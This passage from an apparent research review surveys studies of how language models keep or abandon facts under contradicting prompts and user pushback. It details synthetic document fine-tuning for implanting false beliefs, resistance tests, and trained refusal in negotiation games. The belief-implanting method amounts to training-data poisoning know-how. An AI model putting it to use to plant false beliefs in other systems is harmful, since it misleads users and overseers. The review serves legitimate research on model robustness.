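| Qwen3 4B Base | 2.0 | 5.9 | 65.9 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 14B Base | 25.3 | 31.8 | 24.0 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 32B | 11.4 | 12.6 | 9.3 | 0.07 |
| Ministral 3 14B Instruct | 62.6 | 98.0 | 93.4 | −0.04 |

Pythia may have kept the memorized answer less often for rarer countries partly because it never learned some of their capitals. But without a contradiction in the prompt, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters named at least 85% of the capitals correctly. Even if all the capitals Pythia 12B didn't know belonged to the rarest countries, they would fill only the rarest group and half of the next. In the third-rarest group, it still kept the memorized answer only 16.1% of the time, compared with 74.5% in the most frequent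 group.

The results for the larger Qwen3 models are harder to explain. Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as Pythia, and Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare capitals well enough for frequency to stop mattering. They also suggest that general word frequency is a poor guide to what Qwen3 trained on.

The S-shaped curve in Bayesian accounts is nearly flat at both ends, so a third possibility is that frequency has little visible effect on a model that nearly always follows the prompt, such as Qwen3 14B, or one that nearly always ignores it. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3 14B Base kept between 21% and 32% of its answers in every group and still showed no trend with frequency.

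Other changes to the prompt had effects as large as those of frequency. Qwen3 14B never gave the memorized capital in a sample of 2,000 standard prompts, but it did so 95.0% of the time when the question was rewritten as an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course". When the prompt stated the false capital twice instead of once, the share of answers giving that capital rose to between 85% and 97% in every Pythia model. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the share had been only 29% after a single statement. An exact repetition adds almost no evidence, so the models may have been continuing a repeated pattern.

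Training after pretraining also mattered. Ministral 3's Instruct models kept the memorized capital 41.4 points more often than their base models, on average, while Qwen3's post-trained models kept it 10.0 points less often. Each pair shares the same pretraining, so these differences can't come from how often the models read about the capitals in pretraining.

### When the model has already answered

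Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five chat models in a setting closer to pushback. He sorted 450 questions about subjects such as films and books into three groups by the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. In one condition, a contradicting sentence came before the question. In another, the model answered first, and the user then said that a new source disagreed. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model adopted the contradicting answer.

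| Model | Sentence first, least viewed | Sentence first, most viewed | After its own answer, least viewed | After its own answer, most viewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

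When the sentence came first, popularity made little difference except for Llama. When it came after the models had answered, four of the five held to popular facts more often than to less popular ones, by 21 to 31 points. This fits the S-shaped curve, because a visible earlier answer moved most of the models away from the ceiling. It also agrees with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that Gemma changed its answer less often when it could see its earlier answer.

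The gradient doesn't isolate how often the models keep correct answers, because only 40% to 62% of their initial answers were correct, depending on the model, and the main analysis didn't adjust for this. The models probably answered popular questions correctly more often. In a related test that restated Llama's answer within a single prompt, Llama adopted the contradicting answer on 83.0% of the questions it had first got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right.

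### Initial confidence as the link

Frequency could protect a fact by raising the model's initial confidence, which is the probability it gives its answer before it reads a contradiction. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested the link between confidence and resistance, but not the link between frequency and confidence. They wrote 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, and gave models a document with the answer altered. For GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, whose token probabilities they could read, when the initial probability was 10 percentage points higher, the models adopted the document's answer 1 to 4.5 points less often, depending on the subject.

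Confidence was therefore a useful but incomplete predictor. GPT-4o adopted the document's wrong answer in 60.8% of cases where its own answer had been right. The size of the document's error also affected whether the model accepted it. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o first answered 20 mg, though the correct figure was 30 mg. It accepted 45 mg from an altered document, but when the document said 300 mg, it kept its answer of 20 mg.

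The models also didn't make full use of their own confidence. Wu and colleagues took a model's answers to each question with and without the document, ranked each answer's probability among those of other answers given under the same condition, and chose the higher-ranked answer. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. But it also made the model keep a wrong answer more often when the document was right, in 8.5% of cases instead of 2.1%.

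The link also depends on how researchers measure confidence. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes DynamicQA, a set of questions about facts that never change, change over time or are disputed. Its creators measured uncertainty by semantic entropy, or how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it is asked the same question repeatedly. According to Jeripity Venkata's account of their results, semantic entropy had essentially no correlation (0.003) with how far a contradicting context moved the model, and popularity had only a weak one (0.10 in absolute value).

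None of these studies settles whether frequency helps predict resistance once confidence is known. Yu and colleagues and Du and colleagues counted names in the corpus, but didn't test whether the counts still predicted resistance among facts with equal initial confidence. Wu and colleagues measured confidence but not frequency. Models seldom accepted well-known cities such as Beijing as false capitals, which suggests that confidence in the right answer isn't enough to predict resistance, because a model's initial confidence in Warsaw is the same whichever false capital the prompt gives. But this result concerns the frequency of the rival answer, not of the disputed fact.

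A direct test would compare facts that have the same initial confidence but different frequencies in the training text. It would need to match confidence in log-odds, because large differences in log-odds look small when probabilities are close to 1. Facts at 0.99 and 0.9999 would both fall in the top of the ten groups that Wu and colleagues used, yet the second has twice the log-odds of the first. With groups this coarse, a researcher could conclude that frequency has its own effect when it had only raised confidence within a group.

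### What else varies with frequency

All these comparisons use facts that differ in more than frequency. A fact that appears on many pages is usually about a popular subject, has often been true for longer, and appears in more varied sentences. It may also have fewer competing versions. Any of these differences could produce a correlation with frequency.

The evidence conflicts on whether models hold more firmly to facts that their training text states consistently. Jeripity Venkata used the number of edits to a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, as a sign of how unsettled the information was. Page views predicted resistance, but the number of edits did not improve the prediction. In DynamicQA, how often a fact changes was a better predictor than popularity. Augenstein reports that false contexts moved models more easily on facts that never change than on facts that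 do, which is the opposite of what we would expect if consistent training text made a fact harder to dislodge. The results may differ because Jeripity Venkata's questions were mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film. He also counted edits to the whole entry rather than to the fact in question.

A count of how often two words appear together can include text that doesn't state the fact connecting them. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, studied how such counts relate to what models recall. In their hypothetical example, a model names Toronto as the capital of Canada because "Canada" appears more often with "Toronto" than with "Ottawa". Zhang, Li and Wu, in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, likewise found that models tend to learn which words appear together instead of the fact that connects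 them. A high count could therefore strengthen a wrong answer, or an association that helps little when someone disputes the fact.

Controlled training avoids some of these problems because researchers can write the corpus themselves. *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* reports experiments with synthetic corpora. Models learned to rely on memory for familiar facts and on the prompt for unfamiliar ones only when information repeated within documents, documents contradicted themselves to a moderate degree, and some facts were much more common than others. On this evidence, unequal frequency is necessary but not sufficient for the pattern. The contradictions may matter because they give the model practice at predicting text in which an earlier statement is wrong, but this explanation is speculative.

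### From a false sentence to an arguing user

A model that answers "London" after reading that the capital of Poland is London may be treating the sentence as a premise, as a student does in a reading comprehension test, without having abandoned what it learned. Instructions have a large effect on how often models do this. Jeripity Venkata gave models a contradicting sentence and told them either to use only the document or to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. Claude adopted the contradicting answer 100% of the time under the first instruction and 7.6% under the second. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that a conflict between the prompt and the model's knowledge does little harm to performance on tasks that need little of that knowledge and much more on tasks that depend on it.

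Users also rarely state a false belief as a bare sentence. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) expressed 3,462 false claims in 19 ways each and tested each model only on facts it had first answered correctly. Across 16 models, commands to remember the claim and appeals to authority were more persuasive than average, while questions such as "Isn't London the capital of France?" and reports of what someone else believes were less persuasive. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions generally gave in less, although the instruction-trained Qwen3 8B gave in 18.1 points more often than its base version. Each test used a single statement, so the results don't show how a model would respond to a user who objected again after each reply.

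Tests with artificial conflicts may also overstate how often models resist contradicting text. Augenstein reports that models reject such text more often in synthetic datasets than when it comes from real searches, where direct conflicts are also rarer.

The results are even harder to apply to behaviors, such as refusing a request or keeping a tone. A question about a capital has one correct answer, which researchers can search for in a corpus, while a refusal can take many forms. Much of the training for refusals also comes after pretraining, in thousands of examples instead of billions of pages. A false sentence about a capital gives the model a wrong answer that it can simply copy, but a user who argues against a refusal usually gives reasons to comply, and the model still has to write the response itself.

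## Experiments that vary how much a false belief is trained

Facts that are common in pretraining text differ from rare ones in more than frequency, so it is hard to say why models hold to them. Researchers can control more of these differences by inventing a false claim, generating text that supports it, and choosing how much of that text a model trains on. They can then test whether the model states the claim and whether an opponent can argue it out of the claim. In this work, a model "believes" a claim if it behaves consistently with it in a wide range of contexts, a loose definition used in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025).

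### How synthetic document fine-tuning works

Most of the evidence comes from synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used SDF to train 24 false facts, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They sorted the facts into four classes, based partly on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends.

| Class | Example | What it contradicts |
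|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

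For each fact, the researchers began with a description of a world in which the fact is true, including background, reasons and consequences. One description, for the claim that stock traders unconsciously choose prices at ratios from the Fibonacci sequence, includes an invented discoverer, brain scans that explain the effect, and an analysis of 14 million trades.

A language model then listed types of document that might mention the fact, such as news articles and textbooks. It proposed specific documents of each type, wrote them and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and started each generated document with a tag that the model being trained did not have to predict. Without these two steps, the trained model tended to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

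Finally, they trained the model to predict this text, as in pretraining. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Half of the documents in the run were about one claim. No natural fact makes up that large a share of a model's pretraining data, so the number of documents SDF needs can't be converted into an equivalent number of web pages.

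Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with prompting and mechanistic editing. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers kept the most effective one. Mechanistic editing calculates a change to the weights of one layer that replaces one association with another, so it could connect the best temperature for baking a cake with 450°F instead of 350°F.

### Which beliefs survived an argument

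Slocum and colleagues measured belief by asking open-ended questions about each fact and having a judge model decide whether each answer fit the false account or the true one. They then repeated the questions under three kinds of pressure. First, they told the model in the system prompt that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Second, they asked the model to find the errors in a text that supported the claim. Third, they had Claude 4 Sonnet spend four turns pointing out contradictions and trying to convince the model that the claim was false.

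SDF beliefs withstood all three tests for most classes of fact. The instruction to doubt lowered belief only slightly in SDF models, but substantially in models that had only read the claim in their system prompt. In the debates with Claude, the prompted models often abandoned the claim, while SDF models usually kept it and often argued for it by citing supporting details from the invented account. Mechanistic editing performed poorly even without pressure, because it tended to implant one aspect of a claim without the rest.

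The egregious facts were the main exception. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. A model that usually answers in line with a belief may therefore still reject that belief when asked to examine it.

The researchers trained six of the facts into Qwen3 32B, a model that can reason before answering, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. No method of lengthening the reasoning consistently reduced its belief in those facts, and it changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

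When a simulated web search returned the full true account, belief in the implanted fact fell substantially, much more than it did in response to argument. A search result with the false account also changed the beliefs of the original Llama model, which had no SDF training, and for most classes of fact the change was about as large. On this test, an implanted belief was about as easy to overturn as the model's ordinary knowledge. This agrees with the evidence from pretrained facts that models often adopt whatever an authoritative text in the prompt states.

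The comparison of the three methods shows that training a model on documents can give it a belief that it maintains through a four-turn debate. The methods differ in much more than the amount of training, so the comparison doesn't show how many documents this takes.

### How many documents a belief needs

Slocum and colleagues also trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents per false fact. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents (1 million to 5 million tokens). By 10,000, models usually gave answers consistent with the subtle and before-cutoff facts. Belief in egregious facts kept rising with more documents.

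The paper does not report debate results at each dose for this experiment. It reports three other measures: the open-ended questions, multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option, and context comparison, in which the model reads the full true and false accounts and says which is more likely. The first two measure only the baseline rate. So the dose results show that more training makes a model more likely to state a false claim, but not that it makes the model harder to argue out of it.

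Context comparison is the closest of the three to a test of resistance, because the prompt contains a detailed case against the belief. Scores on it kept rising between 10,000 and 40,000 documents, a range where the more plausible facts already scored high on the other two measures. This is some evidence that extra training protects a belief against contrary text. But the prompt also contains a detailed case for the belief, and no user insists on either account. Kim and Khashabi's results suggest that a side-by-side test like this may not predict how a model responds to pushback.

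Models that score similarly high on the direct questions can also differ in how strongly they hold the false belief. Suppose that training on 10,000 documents raises the probability of the false answer to 0.95 and training on 40,000 raises it to 0.999. The two models would score almost the same on a test of 50 questions. But if each objection subtracted 0.5 from the log-odds, the first would reach even odds after about 6 objections and the second after about 14. An experiment that varies the number of documents therefore needs to challenge the models' answers even at doses where the score on direct questions has leveled off.

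A model can also score high on belief measures when it is only pretending. In a small replication, *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* compared fine-tuning on 10,000 documents with a system prompt that told the model to pretend a false claim about honey was true. The pretending model scored 100% on four belief measures, including an open-ended test and a comparison of the true and false accounts. It still scored at or near 100% under two more system prompts intended as stress tests.

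Slocum and colleagues found a clearer difference between pretending and SDF. A model told to pretend did well on direct questions but poorly when told to scrutinize its own reasoning. They also devised questions where an answer based on the false fact would cause real harm. For subtle and before-cutoff facts, SDF models kept to the belief much more often than the model told to pretend. This makes it less likely that SDF only teaches a model to act out a belief, although the test used the full dose.

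Larger models did not need more training to reach the same level of belief. Across several model families, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, belief in six facts stayed level or rose with size. Arora and colleagues, however, found that larger toy models needed more fine-tuning to shift their prior. The two results may be compatible, because if models of every size were trained past their threshold, the first experiment would not show whether the threshold differs with size.

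### Repeated documents and varied documents

Repeating documents can work about as well as adding new ones when a false claim is fairly plausible, but less well when it is egregious. Slocum and colleagues tested this by fixing the number of training steps and reducing the number of distinct documents. With 2,000 distinct documents, the model was trained on each one 20 times. For the more plausible facts, this produced about as much belief as training once on each of 40,000 documents. For egregious facts it produced less, and for one of them, belief on the open-ended questions fell from 80% to 50%.

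Reading the same documents more than once may even help. *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes experiments at Apollo Research in which models read documents one, three, five or seven times within a fixed budget of about 20.5 million tokens. In several experiments, three passes gave the best recall and the largest changes in behavior, although the model read only a third as many distinct documents as in a single pass. The experiments did not test how the models responded to pushback.

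The effect of repetition also depends on how much the training can change the model. Slocum and colleagues usually used LoRA with rank 64, where the rank limits how complex the change can be. At rank 1, the lowest possible, one pass through 40,000 documents implanted beliefs much less well, but ten passes brought belief back to a high level.

To test variety, the researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, all the texts were paraphrases of the original description. More variety had little effect on the models' answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved how well they applied the claim in other contexts. For example, a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should estimate higher maintenance costs for a bakery's ovens.

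This is an effect of coverage, since training frequency was fixed. It changes how widely the model uses the belief, so a study with only direct questions would miss it. Broader use could also help a model defend the belief in a debate, because an opponent who points out a contradiction is asking about the claim's consequences. But this is a guess, since neither the variety experiment nor the dose experiment reports debate results.

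Højmark and Scheurer's models could recall an implanted fact when asked about it directly, but often didn't use it in tasks where it was relevant. In some experiments, recall improved greatly when they wrote training documents closer to the test situation. For a test on rewriting TypeScript code, for example, they suggest documents about what European regulators require when programmers rewrite TypeScript services, rather than documents about regulators' general preferences. If resistance to pushback works the same way, training on thousands of calm statements of a fact may do little to help a model hold to it in an argument.

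### When more examples do not help

The content of the documents affected belief even when their number stayed the same. Slocum and colleagues had Claude revise a set of poor documents, some of which contradicted the intended account or mentioned it vaguely, in different ways. Making the documents more consistent and more direct substantially increased belief. Added realism mattered much less, and replacing the invented people and institutions with famous ones made no difference.

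Wang and colleagues had found this by accident. Because of a bug in their first pipeline, the model writing the documents never saw the full account, so some documents contradicted it. They had reported that a revision step greatly strengthened belief, but after they fixed the bug, the step helped only modestly. A document that contradicts the claim still adds to the total number of documents, but it probably does little to support the belief.

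Adding examples to mechanistic editing did not reliably improve the results. The researchers reworded each part of a claim in many ways and used AlphaEdit to make an edit for each version. AlphaEdit works best on short associations, such as a country and its capital. A claim with many connected parts doesn't fit this format, and rewording each part doesn't add the connections between them.

Repeating a false claim in training is not enough to make a model believe it. The clearest evidence comes from Slocum and colleagues, who trained a model on generated conversations in which the assistant asserted a false claim. Each conversation began with a system prompt that identified the claim as false and told the assistant to pretend it was true. When they removed the system prompt after training, the model did not believe the claim. It had probably learned to assert the claim only when told to pretend.

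When every document began with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, the warning alone lowered belief only in egregious false claims. The model believed more plausible claims about as much as it did without the warning, even though it could identify the documents as false when asked. So a model can learn a claim from text it would judge unreliable, but it may not learn the claim if the text gives it another reason to make the statement.

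### Plausibility before training

With the amount of training held fixed, much of the variation in belief between facts depended on how plausible they were to the original model. Slocum and colleagues estimated plausibility from the log-probability that the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions, and used an S-shaped curve to predict how strongly the SDF model would believe each of the 24 facts. For most measures, prior plausibility accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between facts (r² close to 0.6). Asking the model to rate a claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted the results less well.

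The Bayesian account may explain why a fixed amount of training could give such different results. Suppose this training always adds 5 to the log-odds of a false claim. If a claim starts with a probability of 0.12, its log-odds are −2, and training raises them to 3, a probability of 0.95. If a claim starts with a probability of 0.0003, its log-odds are about −8, and training raises them only to −3, a probability of 0.05. The second claim would need more training to reach even odds, and if training stopped only slightly past that point, the claim would still be easy to overturn.

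This would explain why egregious beliefs needed more documents and withstood pressure less well. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they showed the model a true and a false account and asked which was true, its belief in the false one fell steadily as the class of claims became less plausible.

Prior plausibility depends both on how well a claim fits the rest of what the model has learned and on how often the true version appears in the training data. Gravity's inverse square law appears on many pages, and much of physics depends on it. The experiment therefore can't show whether the false law is hard to implant because the true one appears so often or because the false one conflicts with what the model has learned about planets and orbits.

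Implanted beliefs also differ from ordinary knowledge inside the model, and the difference tends to be smaller for more plausible beliefs. Slocum and colleagues trained 20 false and 20 true facts into Llama 3.1 8B and fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The probes identified most of the false facts as false, but missed all of the after-cutoff facts and three of the five before-cutoff ones, which were the more plausible classes. A detectable difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a fact, because the probes may respond to quirks of the generated text, such as its frequent use of words expressing surprise.

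### Practice at adopting facts from the prompt

A model might hold to a false claim because it was trained on that claim, or because training made it more likely to accept false claims in general. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) offers a way to distinguish these explanations. Its method, prompt-conditioned SDF, trains one model on documents about many false facts. Each document follows a system prompt that states its fact inside a tag. Sutradhar and Roger then put a new fact in the tag and test whether the model treats it as its own knowledge. The model has not been trained on documents about this fact, but it has been trained extensively to continue text as if the tagged fact were true.

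The researchers worked mainly with Qwen3 8B and varied the number of training facts, with 100 documents for each. On simple questions about unseen facts, the belief rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after 100 training facts and 0.86 after 10,000. From 100 to 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase added about 0.1. The total number of documents also rose, from 10,000 to 1 million, so this experiment alone can't separate the effect of more varied facts from the effect of more training.

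A smaller experiment used 40 training facts throughout and varied the number of documents about each. The table shows the share of answers about 80 unseen facts that followed the tagged fact, and the share that did so without naming the prompt as their source.

| Documents per fact | None (original model) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the fact | 30% | 44% | 46% | 56% | 57% |
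| Followed it without citing the prompt | 8% | 21% | 21% | 28% | 32% |

A single document for each fact produced about half of the total gain, and going from 100 documents to 500 added little. With the first experiment, this suggests that the variety of facts matters more than the number of documents per fact. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different test facts and the original model started from different scores. The unseen facts in the main experiment also came from the same generator as the training facts. On false claims from two public datasets, the share of answers that followed the claim without citing the prompt was lower, but it rose from about 0.16 after 100 training facts to about 0.6 after 4,000.

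Sutradhar and Roger then tested how the model responded to pushback. They first asked the model what it knew about a claim and whether the claim was accurate. Next they asked whether the model was sure, since reliable sources contradicted the claim. Finally, they said that authoritative references stated the opposite and told the model to correct itself. The model passed only if it asserted the false fact at the start and still asserted it after both rebuttals.

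For comparison, the researchers trained 25 separate models with ordinary SDF, each on 10,000 documents about a single fact. When a user disputed the fact, these models held to their beliefs more often than the prompt-conditioned model, which had practiced adopting facts given in its prompt. They also did better on questions that assumed the true version of the fact, in all four plausibility classes. But on questions about a fact's consequences and on rough numerical estimates, the prompt-conditioned model came close to them for every class except after-cutoff facts.

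The total amount of training can't explain this difference. The main prompt-conditioned model trained on 497,460 documents, about 50 times as many as each single-fact model. Those documents covered 1,025 facts, but none concerned the fact under test.

General practice still had a large effect. In a separate test with 80 facts, the original Qwen model held to a false fact in its prompt through both rebuttals in 0.6% of conversations, and the prompt-conditioned model did so in 47%. Further reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt, raised that to 55%. A model can therefore become much more resistant to pushback on a claim without any training examples about it.

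It is hard to attribute the single-fact models' advantage to frequency alone. A model that asserts fewer false facts at the start scores lower on this test even if it gives up the same share of them. The single-fact models had also learned many supporting details to answer objections with, while the prompt-conditioned model had one sentence in its prompt and had to invent the rest. Sutradhar and Roger did not vary the number of documents given to the single-fact models, so we can't tell whether 2,000 would have protected a belief as well as 10,000.

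The single-fact models may also have become more credulous. The researchers asked models whether various things were real, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. On average, the original model gave the invented things a 0.008 probability of being real, compared with 0.343 for the single-fact models and 0.116 for the prompt-conditioned one. Training on one false claim had changed how these models judged unrelated claims, which could explain some of their firmness.

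In some models, internal signs of doubt may predict resistance to pushback better than the number of training documents does. Sutradhar and Roger decoded middle-layer activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". The model with reinforcement learning held to a fact less often under pushback when its activations produced more of these words (rank correlation −0.37). The version without reinforcement learning showed no such relation (0.03).

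The documents may also have shown the model how to answer some objections. Slocum and colleagues' description of the Fibonacci claim explains why people should no longer dismiss such patterns as superstition, so documents based on it probably rebutted some doubts. If so, training on more of them would increase the number of rebuttals as well as statements of the claim. Sutradhar and Roger's pipeline removed any reference to the true version of a fact, and their single-fact models still withstood pushback better than the prompt-conditioned model. This suggests that training on a claim can give a model some resistance even if the training text never mentions the competing answer.

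## Experiments that train models to hold or to give way

The documents used to implant a false belief mostly state the claim, and few show anyone disputing it. Other researchers have trained models on conversations in which the assistant refuses a request, keeps to an answer under pressure, or never has to do either. Some of these experiments greatly changed models' resistance with fewer than a thousand examples, so they can help show which kind of example matters.

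### Refusing to hand over money

In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) had fifteen agents (language models given a role and a goal) play 1,049 games against one another. In each game, a requester tries to raise money for a cause from a holder, using emotion, urgency or logic but no threats or deception. The holder starts with $100, and its system prompt tells it to keep as much as possible but allows it to donate if it thinks a donation is reasonable. Each side has up to ten turns. Because the holder is told to keep as much as it can, the game tests both how well a model follows an order under pressure and how firmly it keeps to its training.

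The choice of holder accounted for 47% of the variation in how much money changed hands, compared with 2% for the choice of requester. Without the three holders that gave away almost nothing and two models that the researchers had fine-tuned, the figures were 22% and 4%.

Holders that refused more often on the first turn gave away less in total (rank correlation −0.73). Part of this correlation is automatic, because a gift on the first turn counts toward the total. When Sadab and colleagues estimated first-turn refusals from half of each holder's games and the total given away from the other half, the correlation was −0.75. Splitting the games this way removes the noise that the two measures shared, but first-turn gifts still count toward the total.

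A holder could also keep most of its money without refusing at once. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused on only 27% of first turns but gave away just 10.8% overall, because its first gifts were small. Holders went on to give everything in 4% of games where their first gift was $5 or less, and in 95% of games where it was above $50. The first gift becomes part of the conversation and may make further giving more likely, just as a visible earlier answer made Gemma more likely to repeat it. But the models that made large first gifts may also be the ones that would have given everything anyway.

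Sadab and colleagues then used training to both raise and lower resistance. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 8,000 persuasive dialogues from public collections, in which the assistant is always the persuader and almost never declines a request. They also used distillation, training a smaller 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate the responses of two stronger models that almost never gave anything as holders.

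| | Persuasion training | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B |
| Training data | 8,000 dialogues (43,914 messages) | 842 turns from 138 games |
| Examples of refusing | Almost none | Every turn |
| Given away before training | 12.4% | 94.8% |
| Given away after training | 83.5% | 1.0% |
| Opponents in the test | 14 | 2 |

The larger dataset lowered resistance and the smaller one raised it, so the amount of data can't explain the direction of the change. The content of the examples is a better explanation. After the persuasion training, Qwen3 8B gave money away on the first turn in 71% of games, compared with 14% before, although the dialogues included no instruction to do so.

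The persuasion experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the lack of refusals. The dialogues also put the assistant in the persuader's role throughout, and the researchers had removed hedging and added a short empathetic opening to most of the assistant's turns. The study had no control set of the same size with some refusals mixed in, which would have helped separate these causes. The original Qwen model also ran through a commercial service, while the fine-tuned one ran as a compressed local copy, but this is unlikely to explain a 71-point difference. A DeepSeek model trained on the same dialogues gave away 43.0%, but its original version did not play.

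The distillation experiment shows that fairly few pressure examples can be enough to make a model give way less. The researchers took games in which Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast had kept the full $100, and gave extra weight to turns that came late in a game or against a strong requester. This expanded the 842 distinct turns to 1,486 rows. Over three passes, the student was trained on at most 4,458 examples, counting repeats. It then gave away less than the original model in all 48 matched comparisons.

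However, the training turns had the same system prompt and format as the test, so the result is weak evidence about how the student would respond to other kinds of request. The researchers didn't vary the number of training turns, so we can't tell whether 80 would have worked as well as 842. The student may have learned to refuse everything, which is a perfect strategy in a game that has no penalty for turning down a good cause.

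### The same number of examples, unequal gains

The same number of pressure examples can have very different effects on different models. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, asked six models yes–no questions about general facts, medical research and whether a post was hateful. They then gave each model up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer. After each message they asked the question again, but kept this check out of the conversation so that it wouldn't influence later turns.

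For each model, the researchers collected conversations in which it answered correctly and then gave in. They trained it on 400 of these to recognize the persuasive tactic and keep the right answer, and set aside another 100 for testing. For comparison, they used a system prompt to instruct the untrained model to maintain correct answers against persuasive arguments. The table gives the percentage of test cases in which a model did not switch from the right answer to the wrong one.

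| Model | No intervention | System prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 |

The scores slightly overstate resistance, because a question the model got wrong from the start also counts as a success. After fine-tuning, Mistral 7B answered 91.9% of questions correctly before any persuasion, then gave up about 23% of those correct answers.

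Each model was trained on 400 examples, all of them pressure examples, but the gains ranged from 0.6 points for Llama 3.3 70B to 43.6 for Mistral 7B. So the number of pressure examples alone doesn't predict resistance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the gains varied because the models differ in architecture, earlier alignment training, and how efficiently they learn from so few examples. They trained GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service and the others with low-rank adaptation, so the training method could explain GPT-4o mini's large gain. It can't explain the gap between Mistral and Llama, which were trained in the same way.

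The study trained each model on only one dose, 400 examples, so its results don't show that frequency is unimportant. That dose might be above a threshold for Mistral and below one for Llama, as in the toy models that shifted their prior only past a certain amount of fine-tuning. Testing this would require training each model on, say, 100, 400, 1,600 and 6,400 examples. The system prompt raised Llama 3.3 70B's score to 39.2%, so the model was able to resist more often than it did after fine-tuning.

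The gains also depended on the format of the conversation. When the researchers asked for a confidence rating along with each answer, fine-tuning raised Mistral's score by 24.0 points instead of 43.6, and Qwen 2.5 72B's by 12.3 instead of 30.0. This suggests that the range of formats in training matters, because resistance learned in one format may be weaker in another. But all the arguments in the test favored a wrong answer, so a model that ignored every argument would have scored well.

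### Keeping a persona

Researchers have also tested how firmly models keep to a trained tone or manner. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained eleven personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately harmful ones, into three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each persona. A larger model responded to many prompts while following these statements, and the model being trained responded to the same prompts without them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trained the model to prefer the larger model's responses over its own.

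In a second stage, the resulting model generated 12,000 transcripts in its new persona and was then trained on them for one pass with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In 10,000 of the transcripts, the model answered one of ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography. The other 2,000 were ten-turn conversations in which the model wrote both sides as the same persona.

Maiya and colleagues tested how firmly the models kept their personas by adding one of eight instructions to 500 new prompts. One instruction was to ignore role-play and answer in a way "that feels true to your real identity". A classifier then tried to identify the persona from each response. Personas set by a system prompt were especially easy to break, and the models often returned to the style of an ordinary assistant. Activation steering did much better on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B but poorly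 on Qwen 2.5 7B. The trained models had the highest average scores, and those trained in both stages did better than those trained only in the first.

This is evidence that training can make a persona harder to remove than prompting can, but the models may not have learned anything that conflicts with the instruction to express their real identity. A model that has written thousands of descriptions of itself as sarcastic can follow that instruction by staying sarcastic. A user's request for a serious tone would conflict with the sarcasm directly.

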